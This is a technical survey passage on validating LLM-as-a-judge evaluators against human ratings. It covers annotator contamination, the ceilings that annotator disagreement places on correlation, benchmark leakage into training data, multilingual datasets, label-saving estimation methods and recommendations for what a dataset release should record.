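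Most of this evidence is about writing or surveys, not about rating texts. Clicking on a number takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to cheat, but judging a long answer or a proof is still hard work. Cheating would also be harder to detect in ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that methods for detecting machine-written text usually need a lot of text, which a numerical rating doesn't provide.

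If annotators do use language models, an LLM judge will usually appear to agree with people more than it does. Suppose a judge matches real human labels on 60% of items and another language model's labels on 90%. If 30% of the "human" labels come from that model, the measured agreement is

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 90\% = 69\%$$

A majority vote does not reliably remove the copied labels. If each of three annotators independently has a 30% chance of copying the same model's answer to a yes-or-no question, at least two will copy it on about 22% of items, and the model's answer becomes the majority label. The annotators will also agree more with one another, which makes the dataset look more reliable.

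Labels copied from a language model may be better than a careless worker's own. Among summaries collected on Prolific, those classified as machine-written kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the rest. But copied labels can't be used to test whether a judge agrees with people. Datasets from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as SummEval, largely avoid this problem.

### Do LLM judges agree more with experts or with non-experts?

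Studies disagree about whether LLM judges rate more like experts or non-experts. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model's ratings were closer to those of non-experts across the rated datasets in JUDGE-BENCH. Narayanan found a judge on SummEval whose ratings followed the experts' and had almost no relation to the crowd's.

The JUDGE-BENCH result depends heavily on a few datasets. GPT-4o's average correlation is 0.65 on the three rated sets listed as having non-expert annotators, and 0.45 on the ten with only experts or professional translators. Four of those ten (the two WMT 2023 sets, Topical-Chat and Persona-Chat) have problems largely unrelated to expertise. Excluding them raises the expert average to 0.60. It also narrows the gap for the other five main models, but doesn't close it.

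SummEval allows a better comparison because both groups rated the same summaries under the same instructions, so differences in task or text can't explain the result. For every quality rated, the gap between the judge's correlations with the two groups' ratings was also far larger than chance would produce.

But SummEval is only one dataset. Its crowd ratings are odd, and only the experts did a second round. Other families of judges might also behave differently from the one Narayanan tested.

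Other comparisons on shared texts don't settle the question either. In translation, Freitag and colleagues found that some automatic metrics came closer to professional translators' ratings than crowdworkers did, which fits the SummEval result. JUDGE-BENCH includes expert and crowd labels for the same 350 DICES conversations. By kappa, three of the six main models were closer to the experts, two were closer to the crowd and one was tied. But all but one of these kappas were negative, so they may reflect a fault in the data.

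To separate the effect of expertise from that of procedure, researchers would have to give both groups the same texts, instructions and number of rounds, and repeat this for several tasks. Existing data rarely allow even a simpler comparison of the groups' labels. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and concluded that few include separate labels from two groups for the same items.

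## How annotator disagreement limits what an evaluator can be shown to do

Even when all of a dataset's annotators come from one pool, its labels depend partly on who happened to rate each output. Three other people from the pool would have given a slightly different average rating, and no evaluator can predict that difference. An evaluator's correlation with the labels therefore has a maximum below 1. This maximum varies between datasets, so a correlation of 0.5 can be mediocre on one and close to the maximum on another.

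### The ceiling on correlation

Think of each rating as a shared opinion, the average that the whole pool would give the text, plus one annotator's deviation from it. If the shared opinion has variance $S$ across texts and the deviations have variance $N$, the reliability of a single rating is $R_1 = S/(S+N)$. This is also the correlation to expect between two annotators. Averaging $k$ annotators leaves $S$ unchanged but cuts the variance of the deviations to $N/k$, provided that the deviations are independent. The reliability of the average is then

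$$R_k = \frac{S}{S+N/k} = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

The last expression is the Spearman–Brown formula. It predicts how closely the averages of two panels of the same size would correlate.

A perfect evaluator would return the shared opinion itself. Its covariance with the panel's average is $S$, because the deviations have nothing to do with the shared opinion. Its Pearson correlation with the average is therefore

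$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S\,(S+N/k)}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this ceiling, and *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) reaches an equivalent one.

For the coherence ratings by SummEval's three experts, Narayanan estimates an $R_1$ of 0.559. The formula gives

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.559}{1 + 2 \times 0.559} = 0.792, \qquad \sqrt{0.792} = 0.890$$

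With one expert instead of three, the ceiling would be 0.75. Narayanan's largest judge reached 0.568, or 64% of the three-expert ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only a small part of why it fell short of 1. The ceilings for the other three qualities range from 0.845 for relevance to 0.982 for consistency.

The ceiling of 0.890 is probably a little low. Narayanan apparently estimated $R_1$ by drawing experts at random, so an expert who is always strict adds to the noise. But the same three experts rated every summary, so a strict expert lowers all the averages equally, which doesn't affect a correlation. One expert's coherence ratings correlated at 0.722 with the average of the other two. If all pairs of experts agree about equally well, this implies a correlation of 0.66 between two experts and a ceiling of 0.92.

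Cumlin also shows how to estimate the ceiling directly from the ratings, even when some items have more ratings than others. For the six summaries in the bridge article example, the human means have a variance of 1.156. The variance among a summary's three ratings averages 0.556, which contributes 0.556/3 = 0.185 to the variance of the means. Subtracting this leaves 0.970 for the shared opinion, so the ceiling is √(0.970/1.156) = 0.92. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each, so six summaries can only illustrate the arithmetic.

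To test the estimate, Cumlin split the raters in each of four datasets into halves and compared the predicted correlation between the halves with the actual one. On one set of speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual one was 0.801. In the worst case, the prediction was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297. None of the four datasets contains written text, but the derivation does not depend on what people rated.

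The ceiling is most useful for finding out why an evaluator did badly. A program that rates speech quality correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.873 overall, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation fell to 0.392 while the ceiling fell only to 0.701, so noisy ratings can't fully explain the program's poor result.

### Why models can exceed JUDGE-BENCH's upper bound

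The upper bounds in JUDGE-BENCH measure something else. Bavaresco and colleagues picked one annotator's answer at random for each item, compared these answers with the aggregate labels, and averaged the result over 1,000 repetitions. The bound therefore shows how well one person matches the group. One person's ratings are noisier than a perfect evaluator's, which lowers the bound. They are also part of the average, which raises it. Under the assumptions above, the bound for ratings should come to

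$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)R_1}{k}}$$

With the published alphas in place of $R_1$, this formula comes close to the published bounds:

| Dataset | Alpha | Annotators per item | Published bound | Bound from the formula | Ceiling $\sqrt{R_k}$ | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-generation | 0.41 | About 18 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | 0.50 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
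| NewsRoom | 0.11 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| WMT 2020, Chinese–English | 0.09 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

On the recipes, GPT-4o beat the bound but stayed well below the ceiling. It predicted the average of about 18 participants better than a typical participant did. A predictor can do this without any special insight into recipes, because it doesn't share each participant's quirks. Passing the bound therefore doesn't prove that a model exceeds human ability.

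The bound can also be too high. With three annotators, this happens whenever $R_1$ is below 0.25, because each person's own rating then makes up a large part of a noisy average. An evaluator that has reached the true ceiling would then still appear to have room for improvement.

In the last two rows, GPT-4o's score is above the calculated ceiling. With nearly 20,000 Chinese–English translations, luck can't explain this, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. The scores are Spearman correlations and the ceiling is for Pearson's, but the two rarely differ by this much. The annotators may have differed mainly in strictness, as SummEval's experts seem to have, and these differences may have partly cancelled out in the averages. Anyone who calculates a ceiling from a published alpha should first check whether strict and lenient annotators account for the low agreement.

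### Replacing one annotator with a model

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) explicitly uses the individual annotator as the standard. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model's answer or that annotator's is closer to the remaining annotators' answers. The model wins against an annotator if it does at least as well as that person, or worse by no more than a margin chosen in advance to allow for the model being cheaper. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Across ten datasets, six models and four prompting methods, models sometimes passed, and commercial models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

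The noisier the annotators are, the easier it is for a judge to replace one of them. Under the simple model of ratings above, an annotator's correlation with the average of the others is $\sqrt{R_1}$ times the ceiling for that average. A judge must therefore reach 75% of the ceiling to equal one annotator if $R_1$ is 0.559, but only 32% if $R_1$ is 0.10.

The original test requires the same annotators to judge every item, which crowdsourced datasets rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human answers for each, and replaces one of these with the model's answer. If the mixed panels agree with one another about as well as the all-human panels, the model passes. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

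A model that judges as well as one person may still do worse than a small group. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined tests made of sentence pairs, each with one sentence that is supposed to be grammatical and one that is not. It tested whether models could find the pairs where native speakers don't support the intended answer. On a French test, the best model-based method did as well as one human judge but not as well as three. On an English test, a panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although native speakers rejected the intended answer in 5.5%. Replacing three human judges with one model that "matches human annotators" would have left many bad pairs in the test. The French result is the weaker of the two because the human judgments had a reliability of only 0.454, below the study's preset minimum.

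### Items on which everyone agreed

Instead of correcting for disagreement with a formula, one can look separately at the items on which annotators agreed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, did this with several datasets. One was MNLI, whose annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each of about 10,000 pairs has five human labels. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and its label is the majority of 20 runs:

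| Annotators' answers | Share of items | Alpha among annotators | Alpha, judge and majority | Raw agreement, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five the same | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four the same | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer the same | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with the majority slightly more than people agree with one another. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion created by the uncertain items, because on the unanimous ones the judge falls well short of the annotators' perfect agreement. They use a random labeller to show how the illusion arises. If two people disagree about an item, a third label chosen at random can't lower their agreement, since it will either match one of them or disagree with both.

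The comparison with an alpha of 1.00 is unfair, though, because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement. A sixth annotator would also have disagreed with the other five sometimes. The raw agreement in the last column is more informative. The judge disagreed with all five annotators on 11% of the unanimous items, and on 20% of those in SNLI, a similar dataset. Few of these disagreements can be due to noise in the labels, so they are a good place for a developer to start looking for the judge's own mistakes.

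On SummEval, limiting the comparison to summaries that the experts rated unanimously lowered one measure of a model judge's agreement with them and raised another. For Mistral Large's coherence scores, alpha fell from 0.49 on all summaries to 0.35 on the unanimous 12%, while the Spearman correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Mistral Large put the summaries in roughly the right order, but it never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although 24% of the summaries had a median expert rating of 5. Its scores were furthest off at the two ends of the scale, where the experts agreed most.

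Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no single correct rating. It groups the items by their median human rating, then compares the distribution of all human ratings in each group with the distribution of the judge's ratings. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale would score poorly. But the measure can fail to detect when a judge gives the right mix of ratings but to the wrong items within a group, so they recommend reporting it alongside the results for unanimous items.

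### When more than one answer is defensible

Even without disagreeing with anyone else, a careful annotator may find several answers to the same question reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such questions, for example whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Most datasets make annotators pick one answer, but the paper proposes letting them select every answer they find reasonable.

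In an invented example, 100 annotators must label a comment toxic or not toxic, and they split evenly. This could happen because 50 are sure it is toxic and 50 are sure it isn't, or because all 100 find both labels reasonable and pick one at random. A developer who wants to block anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should block the comment only in the second case, but the forced choices are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't be used to determine which answers annotators find reasonable unless the instructions specify what to do when several answers fit.

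The problem affects judges because they don't choose between reasonable answers the way people do. If a judge and the annotators all rate both answers as reasonable, but the judge then tends to choose "not toxic" and the annotators "toxic", the judge will get a low score. Another judge may get a high score because it happens to favor the same answer as the annotators.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial models on 11 tasks, including toxicity and the qualities rated in SummEval. They selected the best judge by various measures of agreement, then checked how well it did at a practical task, such as matching people's decisions about what to block. Judges selected on forced choices did up to 31% worse than judges selected on full sets of reasonable answers. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by forced choices,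 while Mistral Small, the best judge by the other method, ranked seventh.

However, the human data in this comparison are partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contain only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They took the range of assumptions from the models, whose estimated rates on SummEval's fluency question ran from 0.10 to 0.53. The best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as theirs until the assumed rate reached 0.2 or 0.3. Whether the problem is serious in practice therefore depends on how often real annotators would accept both answers, which the study did not measure.

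In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, just 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct most of the error. For new datasets, they recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators exactly when to use it. They also found that measures like Elangovan and colleagues' don't solve the problem, because they still compare forced choices.

### Is disagreement noise?

The formula for the ceiling treats every deviation from the average as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that people may give different labels because a question asks for an opinion or has several plausible answers, and that trying to remove this variation assumes a single truth. The design of DICES reflects a similar view.

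Both kinds of deviation exist, and $N$ combines them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical model that separates them. The model has separate components for an item's difficulty, an annotator's general bias, passing noise, and how a particular annotator relates to a particular item. It also includes a check of whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator fits a task better.

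A simpler check is to ask the same people twice. Suppose two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.40, while each annotator's ratings correlate at 0.80 with that same person's ratings a month later. Then about 40% of the variance is shared opinion, another 40% is stable personal opinion, and only 20% is noise. An evaluator that predicts the average opinion could reach a correlation of √0.40 = 0.63 with one person's ratings. One that had learned that person's taste could reach √0.80 = 0.89. Treating all the disagreement as noise would hide this difference, which matters to anyone building a personal assistant. (Someone who consistently misreads the instructions would also look like a person with stable opinions.)

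But a developer choosing which of two systems to release to everybody needs one score for each. The average rating is a reasonable choice, even if few annotators would have given that exact rating. Plank's objection is stronger for single items, such as the joke about gamblers that 55 of 100 annotators called safe.

Preserving disagreement also takes more annotators per text than most datasets have. If 30% of people object to a text, a panel of three will include no objectors 34% of the time, and its answers will then look the same as those for a harmless text.

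### Consistent but wrong

A high ceiling doesn't show that annotators rated the right thing. For coherence, SummEval's crowdworkers have a ceiling of 0.911, slightly above the experts' 0.890, but only because there were five crowdworkers; with three, it would be 0.863. The usual correction for noise is to divide a judge's correlation by the ceiling. For Narayanan's judge, this gives 0.64 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowdworkers, which leaves the conflict between the two panels as large as before. Annotators who all rewarded long summaries would also be highly reliable, and an evaluator that counted words could come close to their ceiling.

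A judge model that gives more consistent ratings doesn't necessarily agree more with experts. In Elangovan and colleagues' experiments on coherence, Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings were more consistent across runs than Mistral Large's (alpha 0.83 against 0.78) but agreed less with the experts' ratings (0.24 against 0.49).

Norman and colleagues found an extreme form of this when they ran 16 of their 21 judges several times on the same pairs of answers and also swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a reliability above 0.95, yet they had the strongest preference for one position. High reliability does not rule out such a preference, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. A judge with no preference would choose each position half of the time, but Qwen's share was off by 19 percentage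 points and Gemini's by 13.

High consistency was also easy to get in this study because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. In earlier work they cite, models gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at that setting, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Since repeating a run at zero mostly tests the software, the money is better spent on swapping the order of the answers.

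A judge can apply a scale consistently but in reverse. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate a shop's chatbot replies on scales from 1 to 5, where a 5 for toxicity means the reply is harmless. With a short description of the scale, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 with the human ratings. Reversing its scores raised this to 0.39, so it had partly read the scale backwards. With the full guideline the annotators used, its alpha was 0.64.

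Janusko and colleagues then trained the judges on 9,615 examples of the annotators' average ratings. They left the models unchanged and trained only a short string of numbers placed before each prompt. For the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, alpha on the bias scale rose from −0.76 to 0.75. They chose the better of two versions on the test data, which inflates the result a little. Such training is useful if the annotators' ratings are the ones a company wants, but the model learned to reproduce those ratings and would have reproduced any mistakes in them too.

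## How datasets go out of date and what a new one should record

Even accurate labels become less useful over time. The systems that wrote the judged texts become outdated, the labels can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test, and copies of the files lose information. Most datasets for testing judges also covered only English from the start.

### Old systems and narrow gaps

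Large differences in quality are easy to detect, and older datasets contain many of them. GPT-4 matched MT-Bench's voters more often when the two models being compared were far apart in quality. Most evaluators of factual consistency did worse on AggreFact's newer CNN/DailyMail summaries than on its oldest ones.

The gaps between the best models' ratings have become narrow. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers by 16 language models to open-ended requests on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages ran from 4.27 for Mistral 7B to 6.13 for GPT-4.1, but the ten best models were within 0.26 points of one another. Mistral 7B alone accounts for more than half of the variance among the 16 averages, so a correlation across all of them largely measures whether an evaluator gave that model a low score.

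A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the evaluator's errors stay the same size. If its Pearson correlation with people is $r$ across all systems, and the standard deviation of the human averages shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its former value, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Among the ten best models here, $u$ is about 0.17. An evaluator's correlation of 0.95 across all 16 models would drop to about 0.46 among these ten.

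The best judges probably did better than that. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 each ordered 95% of the pairs of models (about 114 of 120) as people did. Even if all six of a judge's mistakes were among the 45 pairs formed by the ten best models, it would have ordered 39 of those pairs correctly (87%). On single answers, however, the two judges' accuracy was only 0.56 and 0.57, with credit for correct ties.

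Harder source texts can widen the gaps between systems again. Kocmi and colleagues selected difficult texts for WMT's 2025 translation campaign, which compared 60 systems. The results then apply to difficult texts, and a system's weaknesses on those may differ from its weaknesses in everyday use.

### Labels in the training data

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, analyzed 255 papers that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that researchers had exposed these models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in the first year after release. OpenAI's data policy allowed it to train on what people typed into ChatGPT's website. Leakage was therefore possible on a large scale, but the study doesn't show how much OpenAI trained on the samples or how far any score rose as a result.

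An LLM judge whose training data included a dataset's summaries still has to rate them, but if the data also included the ratings, the judge may have memorized those. If a judge has memorized the labels of 20% of the items and agrees with people on 70% of the rest, its measured agreement is 76%.

A new dataset can also contain old texts. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides new human labels for pairs of answers, but 100 of its 125 English requests, and the answers to them, come from AlpacaEval, an older public test. The other 25 requests use articles from CNN/DailyMail. Some of the answers are by models as old as GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. A current judge may have seen these texts in training, though not the labels.

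The best protection is to collect new texts and labels regularly. WMT does this every year, using the most recent source texts it can find. Developers can openly train evaluators on earlier years' ratings because the next test uses new ones.

### Beyond English

Mikhailov and colleagues list 12 earlier benchmarks for judges and similar evaluators, seven of which are only in English. Of the other five, only REPA (Russian) and MENLO (47 language varieties) rely entirely on human labels.

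PRIMEAPE has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages: 1,242 in English, 200 each in Urdu, Hindi and Yoruba, 174 in Norwegian, 103 in French and 86 in Spanish. Fifteen annotators with native or near-native skills judged the pairs, with one annotator per pair. They chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, which produced 11,025 labels, and explained each choice in writing. At 12 minutes per pair and $25 an hour, a pair cost about $5.

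The languages with fewer pairs provide less information than these totals suggest. In French, 95.1% of the naturalness labels are ties, so only five pairs have an answer judged more natural. In Spanish, 98.8% of the truthfulness labels are ties, so only one pair has an answer judged more truthful. In Hindi, only 2.5% of the naturalness labels are ties. The annotators probably differed in how readily they called a tie, though the models may write equally natural French. The data can't settle this because each pair was labeled only once.

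Accuracy is also hard to interpret when ties or other answers are very common. The best of 12 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the labels, averaged over languages and qualities, but always giving the most common label would match 66.0%. The gap in macro F1 was larger, 49.4% for the judge against 28.3% for the most common label, which shows that the judge did use information in the texts.

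The WMT25 multilingual task covers more languages, though people rated only part of the output:

| Task | Languages in the test | Languages with human labels | Outputs people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 30 | 16 | Marked errors and scores, as in WMT's main campaign |
| Open-ended answers | 20 | 10 | 46 answers per model and language, 16 models |
| Summaries of customer reviews | 14 | 12 in the published results | 18 summaries per model and language, 17 models |
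| Linguistic puzzles | 15 | None (answer key) | – |

Annotators rated 7,360 answers for instruction following, naturalness and coherence, and 3,672 summaries for faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence.

Human labels revealed problems that did not show up in automatic scores. Models asked for Egyptian Arabic mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, and people marked the translations down sharply. DeepSeek V3 did much worse in Serbian than its automatic ranking suggested. A developer who had validated an evaluator only on English or German would have had no warning of either problem.

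Some of the summary labels may be wrong because annotators relied on machine translation. The customer reviews were in several languages, but annotators had to know only English and the language of the summary. For reviews in other languages, they used English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a translation dropped a detail that the summary included, an annotator could call a faithful summary unfaithful.

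### Copies that lose information

SummEval's original host refused access when Narayanan tried it in August 2026. Copies exist elsewhere, but they differ. One contains only the average score for each summary, so it doesn't show where annotators disagreed. Another has 1,700 rows and 17 systems instead of 1,600 and 16.

Narayanan used a third copy, from another paper's repository, and recalculated alpha to check that the ratings were the original ones. Even in a complete copy, the identifier is for the article, so all 16 systems' summaries of that article share it. A program that treats it as a summary's identifier will silently reduce 1,600 items to 100.

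Some datasets omit information from their original release. ChaosNLI, which has many labels for each pair of sentences, gives the number of votes for each answer but not who cast them. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the labels from the three annotators who agreed most on each item, out of as many as five, which makes the annotators look more consistent than they were. Even if five annotators chose between two answers at random, at least three would agree on every item, so the published labels would always be unanimous.

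Narayanan audited 13 resources to see whether they allow the comparison that exposed the split between SummEval's experts and crowdworkers. The audit has eight criteria, and these are the numbers of resources that meet each one:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two identifiable annotator pools | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| The pools judged the same items | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Separate labels for each pool | 7 | 2 | 4 |
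| At least 300 items | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| At least three annotators per pool and item | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Source texts available | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Ratings on a scale | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Outputs from several systems or conditions | 8 | 0 | 5 |

More datasets were ruled out for lacking a second pool of annotators than for any other reason. Only SummEval allowed the full check on individual items. WMT allowed it only for whole systems, because most of its direct assessment ratings come from one or two people per passage, too few to compare individual translations.

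However, the audit is strict. Both parts of DICES fail it because one chatbot wrote all the replies, so the data can't be used to compare systems, although researchers can still use it to compare groups of annotators on each conversation. The audit also leaves out some relevant data, such as the medical questions that both a nurse and crowdworkers labelled. Datasets in which two pools of annotators labelled the same items are rare, but slightly more common than the audit's figure of one in 13.

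### Combining a few new labels with many automatic scores

A developer who can't afford to label a whole new dataset can label part of it and use an evaluator for the rest. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this prediction-powered evaluation and apply it to comparisons of translation systems. The estimated difference in quality between systems A and B is

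$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in human scores on the labelled passages. The two values of $\bar{f}$ are the average differences in the evaluator's scores, one on the passages without human labels and one on those with them. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the evaluator follows people:

$$\lambda = \frac{r\,s_d/s_f}{1+L/U}$$

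$L$ and $U$ are the numbers of passages with and without human labels, $r$ is the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, and $s_d$ and $s_f$ are their standard deviations.

Suppose people score both systems' translations of 100 passages, and A leads by 3 points on average. The evaluator puts A ahead by 5 points on these passages but by only 4 on another 900. The labelled passages apparently suited A, so its lead should shrink. If $r$ is 0.4, $s_d$ is 20 and $s_f$ is 10, then $\lambda$ is 0.8/(1 + 100/900) = 0.72, and the estimate is

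$$3 + 0.72 \times (4 - 5) = 2.28$$

If the evaluator favours A by the same amount everywhere, the subtraction removes that bias. This works only if the labelled passages are a random sample. If the developer had people label the hardest passages and left the easy ones to the evaluator, the result could still be biased.

The share of human labels saved is $r^2 \times U/(L+U)$, here 0.16 × 0.9, or 14.4%. The 100 labels therefore give the same precision as about 117 would alone. The margin of error falls from 3.9 points to 3.6, which is still too wide to tell which system is better.

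Gao and colleagues found savings of about this size. The figures below are averages over pairs of systems and assume many more passages without labels than with them:

| WMT data | Best evaluator | Saving | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English–German | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| 2022, English–Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 2022, Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 2023, English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
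| 2023, Japanese–English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |

An evaluator that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save many human labels. On Japanese–English translation, the LLM judge GEMBA-MQM ranked third of 35 evaluators on soft pairwise accuracy but 16th on label savings, at 6.2%. Savings depend on how closely an evaluator's scores track human scores from passage to passage, where LLM judges have been weaker. These evaluators date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may save more.

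The savings are modest, but using the evaluator alone would be much less reliable. In one test with a GEMBA judge, 95% confidence intervals from automatic scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while those from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time.

The standard test for a difference between two systems is less reliable with very few labels. In simulations with 20 labels and no real difference, it wrongly found one in up to 12% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the sign of the differences at random, kept the error rate near 5%. Gao and colleagues also recommend judging both systems on the same passages. Using different passages raised the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

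No formula can correct for using the wrong annotators. With SummEval's crowdworkers, the method would estimate the crowd's average rating well, but that average is almost useless for telling which system is better.

### Spending labels on close contests

A uniform campaign collects as many labels for the worst system as for the best. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results so far to choose which system to judge next. After every system has been judged on five items, one version picks the next system with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 15 systems, the top-ranked system gets about 30% of the remaining labels and the last gets 2%, compared with 6.7% each in a uniform campaign.

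Another version estimates how likely each pair of systems is to be in the right order. It then collects the next label for the system where one more judgment would reduce the uncertainty most, with extra weight on the top ranks. Most labels therefore go to systems that are hard to separate, and a leader that is far ahead gets few more.

Zouhar and colleagues simulated these methods on 37 WMT campaigns from 2023 to 2025, with about 290,000 human scores. They measured agreement with the full ranking using a version of Kendall's tau that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. At equal budgets, tau averaged 0.924 with uniform labelling, 0.951 with sampling by rank and 0.950 with the search for close contests. The weighted share of misordered pairs was therefore 3.8% with uniform labelling and about 2.5% with either of the other methods.

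The gain comes with a less accurate ranking of the weaker systems. Sampling by rank lowered ordinary tau, which weights all ranks equally, from 0.892 to 0.885. A team choosing among small, cheap models near the bottom of the list would be better off with uniform labelling.

The order of the passages can also distort the results, because systems with few labels have them only for the first passages in the queue. When the easiest passages came first, weighted tau for sampling by rank fell to 0.849. Estimating and correcting for each passage's difficulty raised it to 0.903, still below the value for uniform labelling with a random order.

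WMT used dynamic sampling in its 2026 campaign. Annotators in such a campaign see better and better translations and may become stricter over time, a risk that Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who later tests an evaluator on the data should also know that most of the labels are for translations from the strongest systems. This makes the test harder and more relevant to current systems, but its scores aren't comparable with those from a campaign with uniform sampling.

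### What a new release should record

Most of these problems are cheap to prevent when a dataset is new and hard to repair afterwards. A release should include the following:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every annotator's answer, with an anonymous identifier and the annotator's pool | Averages hide disagreement, as in one SummEval copy, and vote counts without identifiers hide who disagreed, as in ChaosNLI |
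| Answers left out of the final labels, and the reason | Annotators look too consistent, as in HelpSteer |
| A second pool's answers on at least some of the same items | Nobody can tell whether another group would rank the systems differently, the gap that eliminated most of the audited datasets |
| Separate identifiers for the item, source text and system | A program merges different summaries of one article |
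| The version and date of each system | Users can't tell whether an evaluator has faced anything like current models |
| The dates of the texts and labels, and where else they have appeared | Users can't judge whether a model saw them in training |
| The number of labels and ties for each language and question | A dataset appears to cover French naturalness with 103 pairs when only five have a preferred answer |
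| Exactly what annotators saw, including machine translations | An error in a translated review looks like an error in the summary |
| How the makers chose the items and systems, and in what order people judged them | Selective labelling biases plain averages |
| A version number, row count, checksum (a code that changes if the file does), licence and second host | Users can't recognize an altered copy, or lose access when the original host closes |
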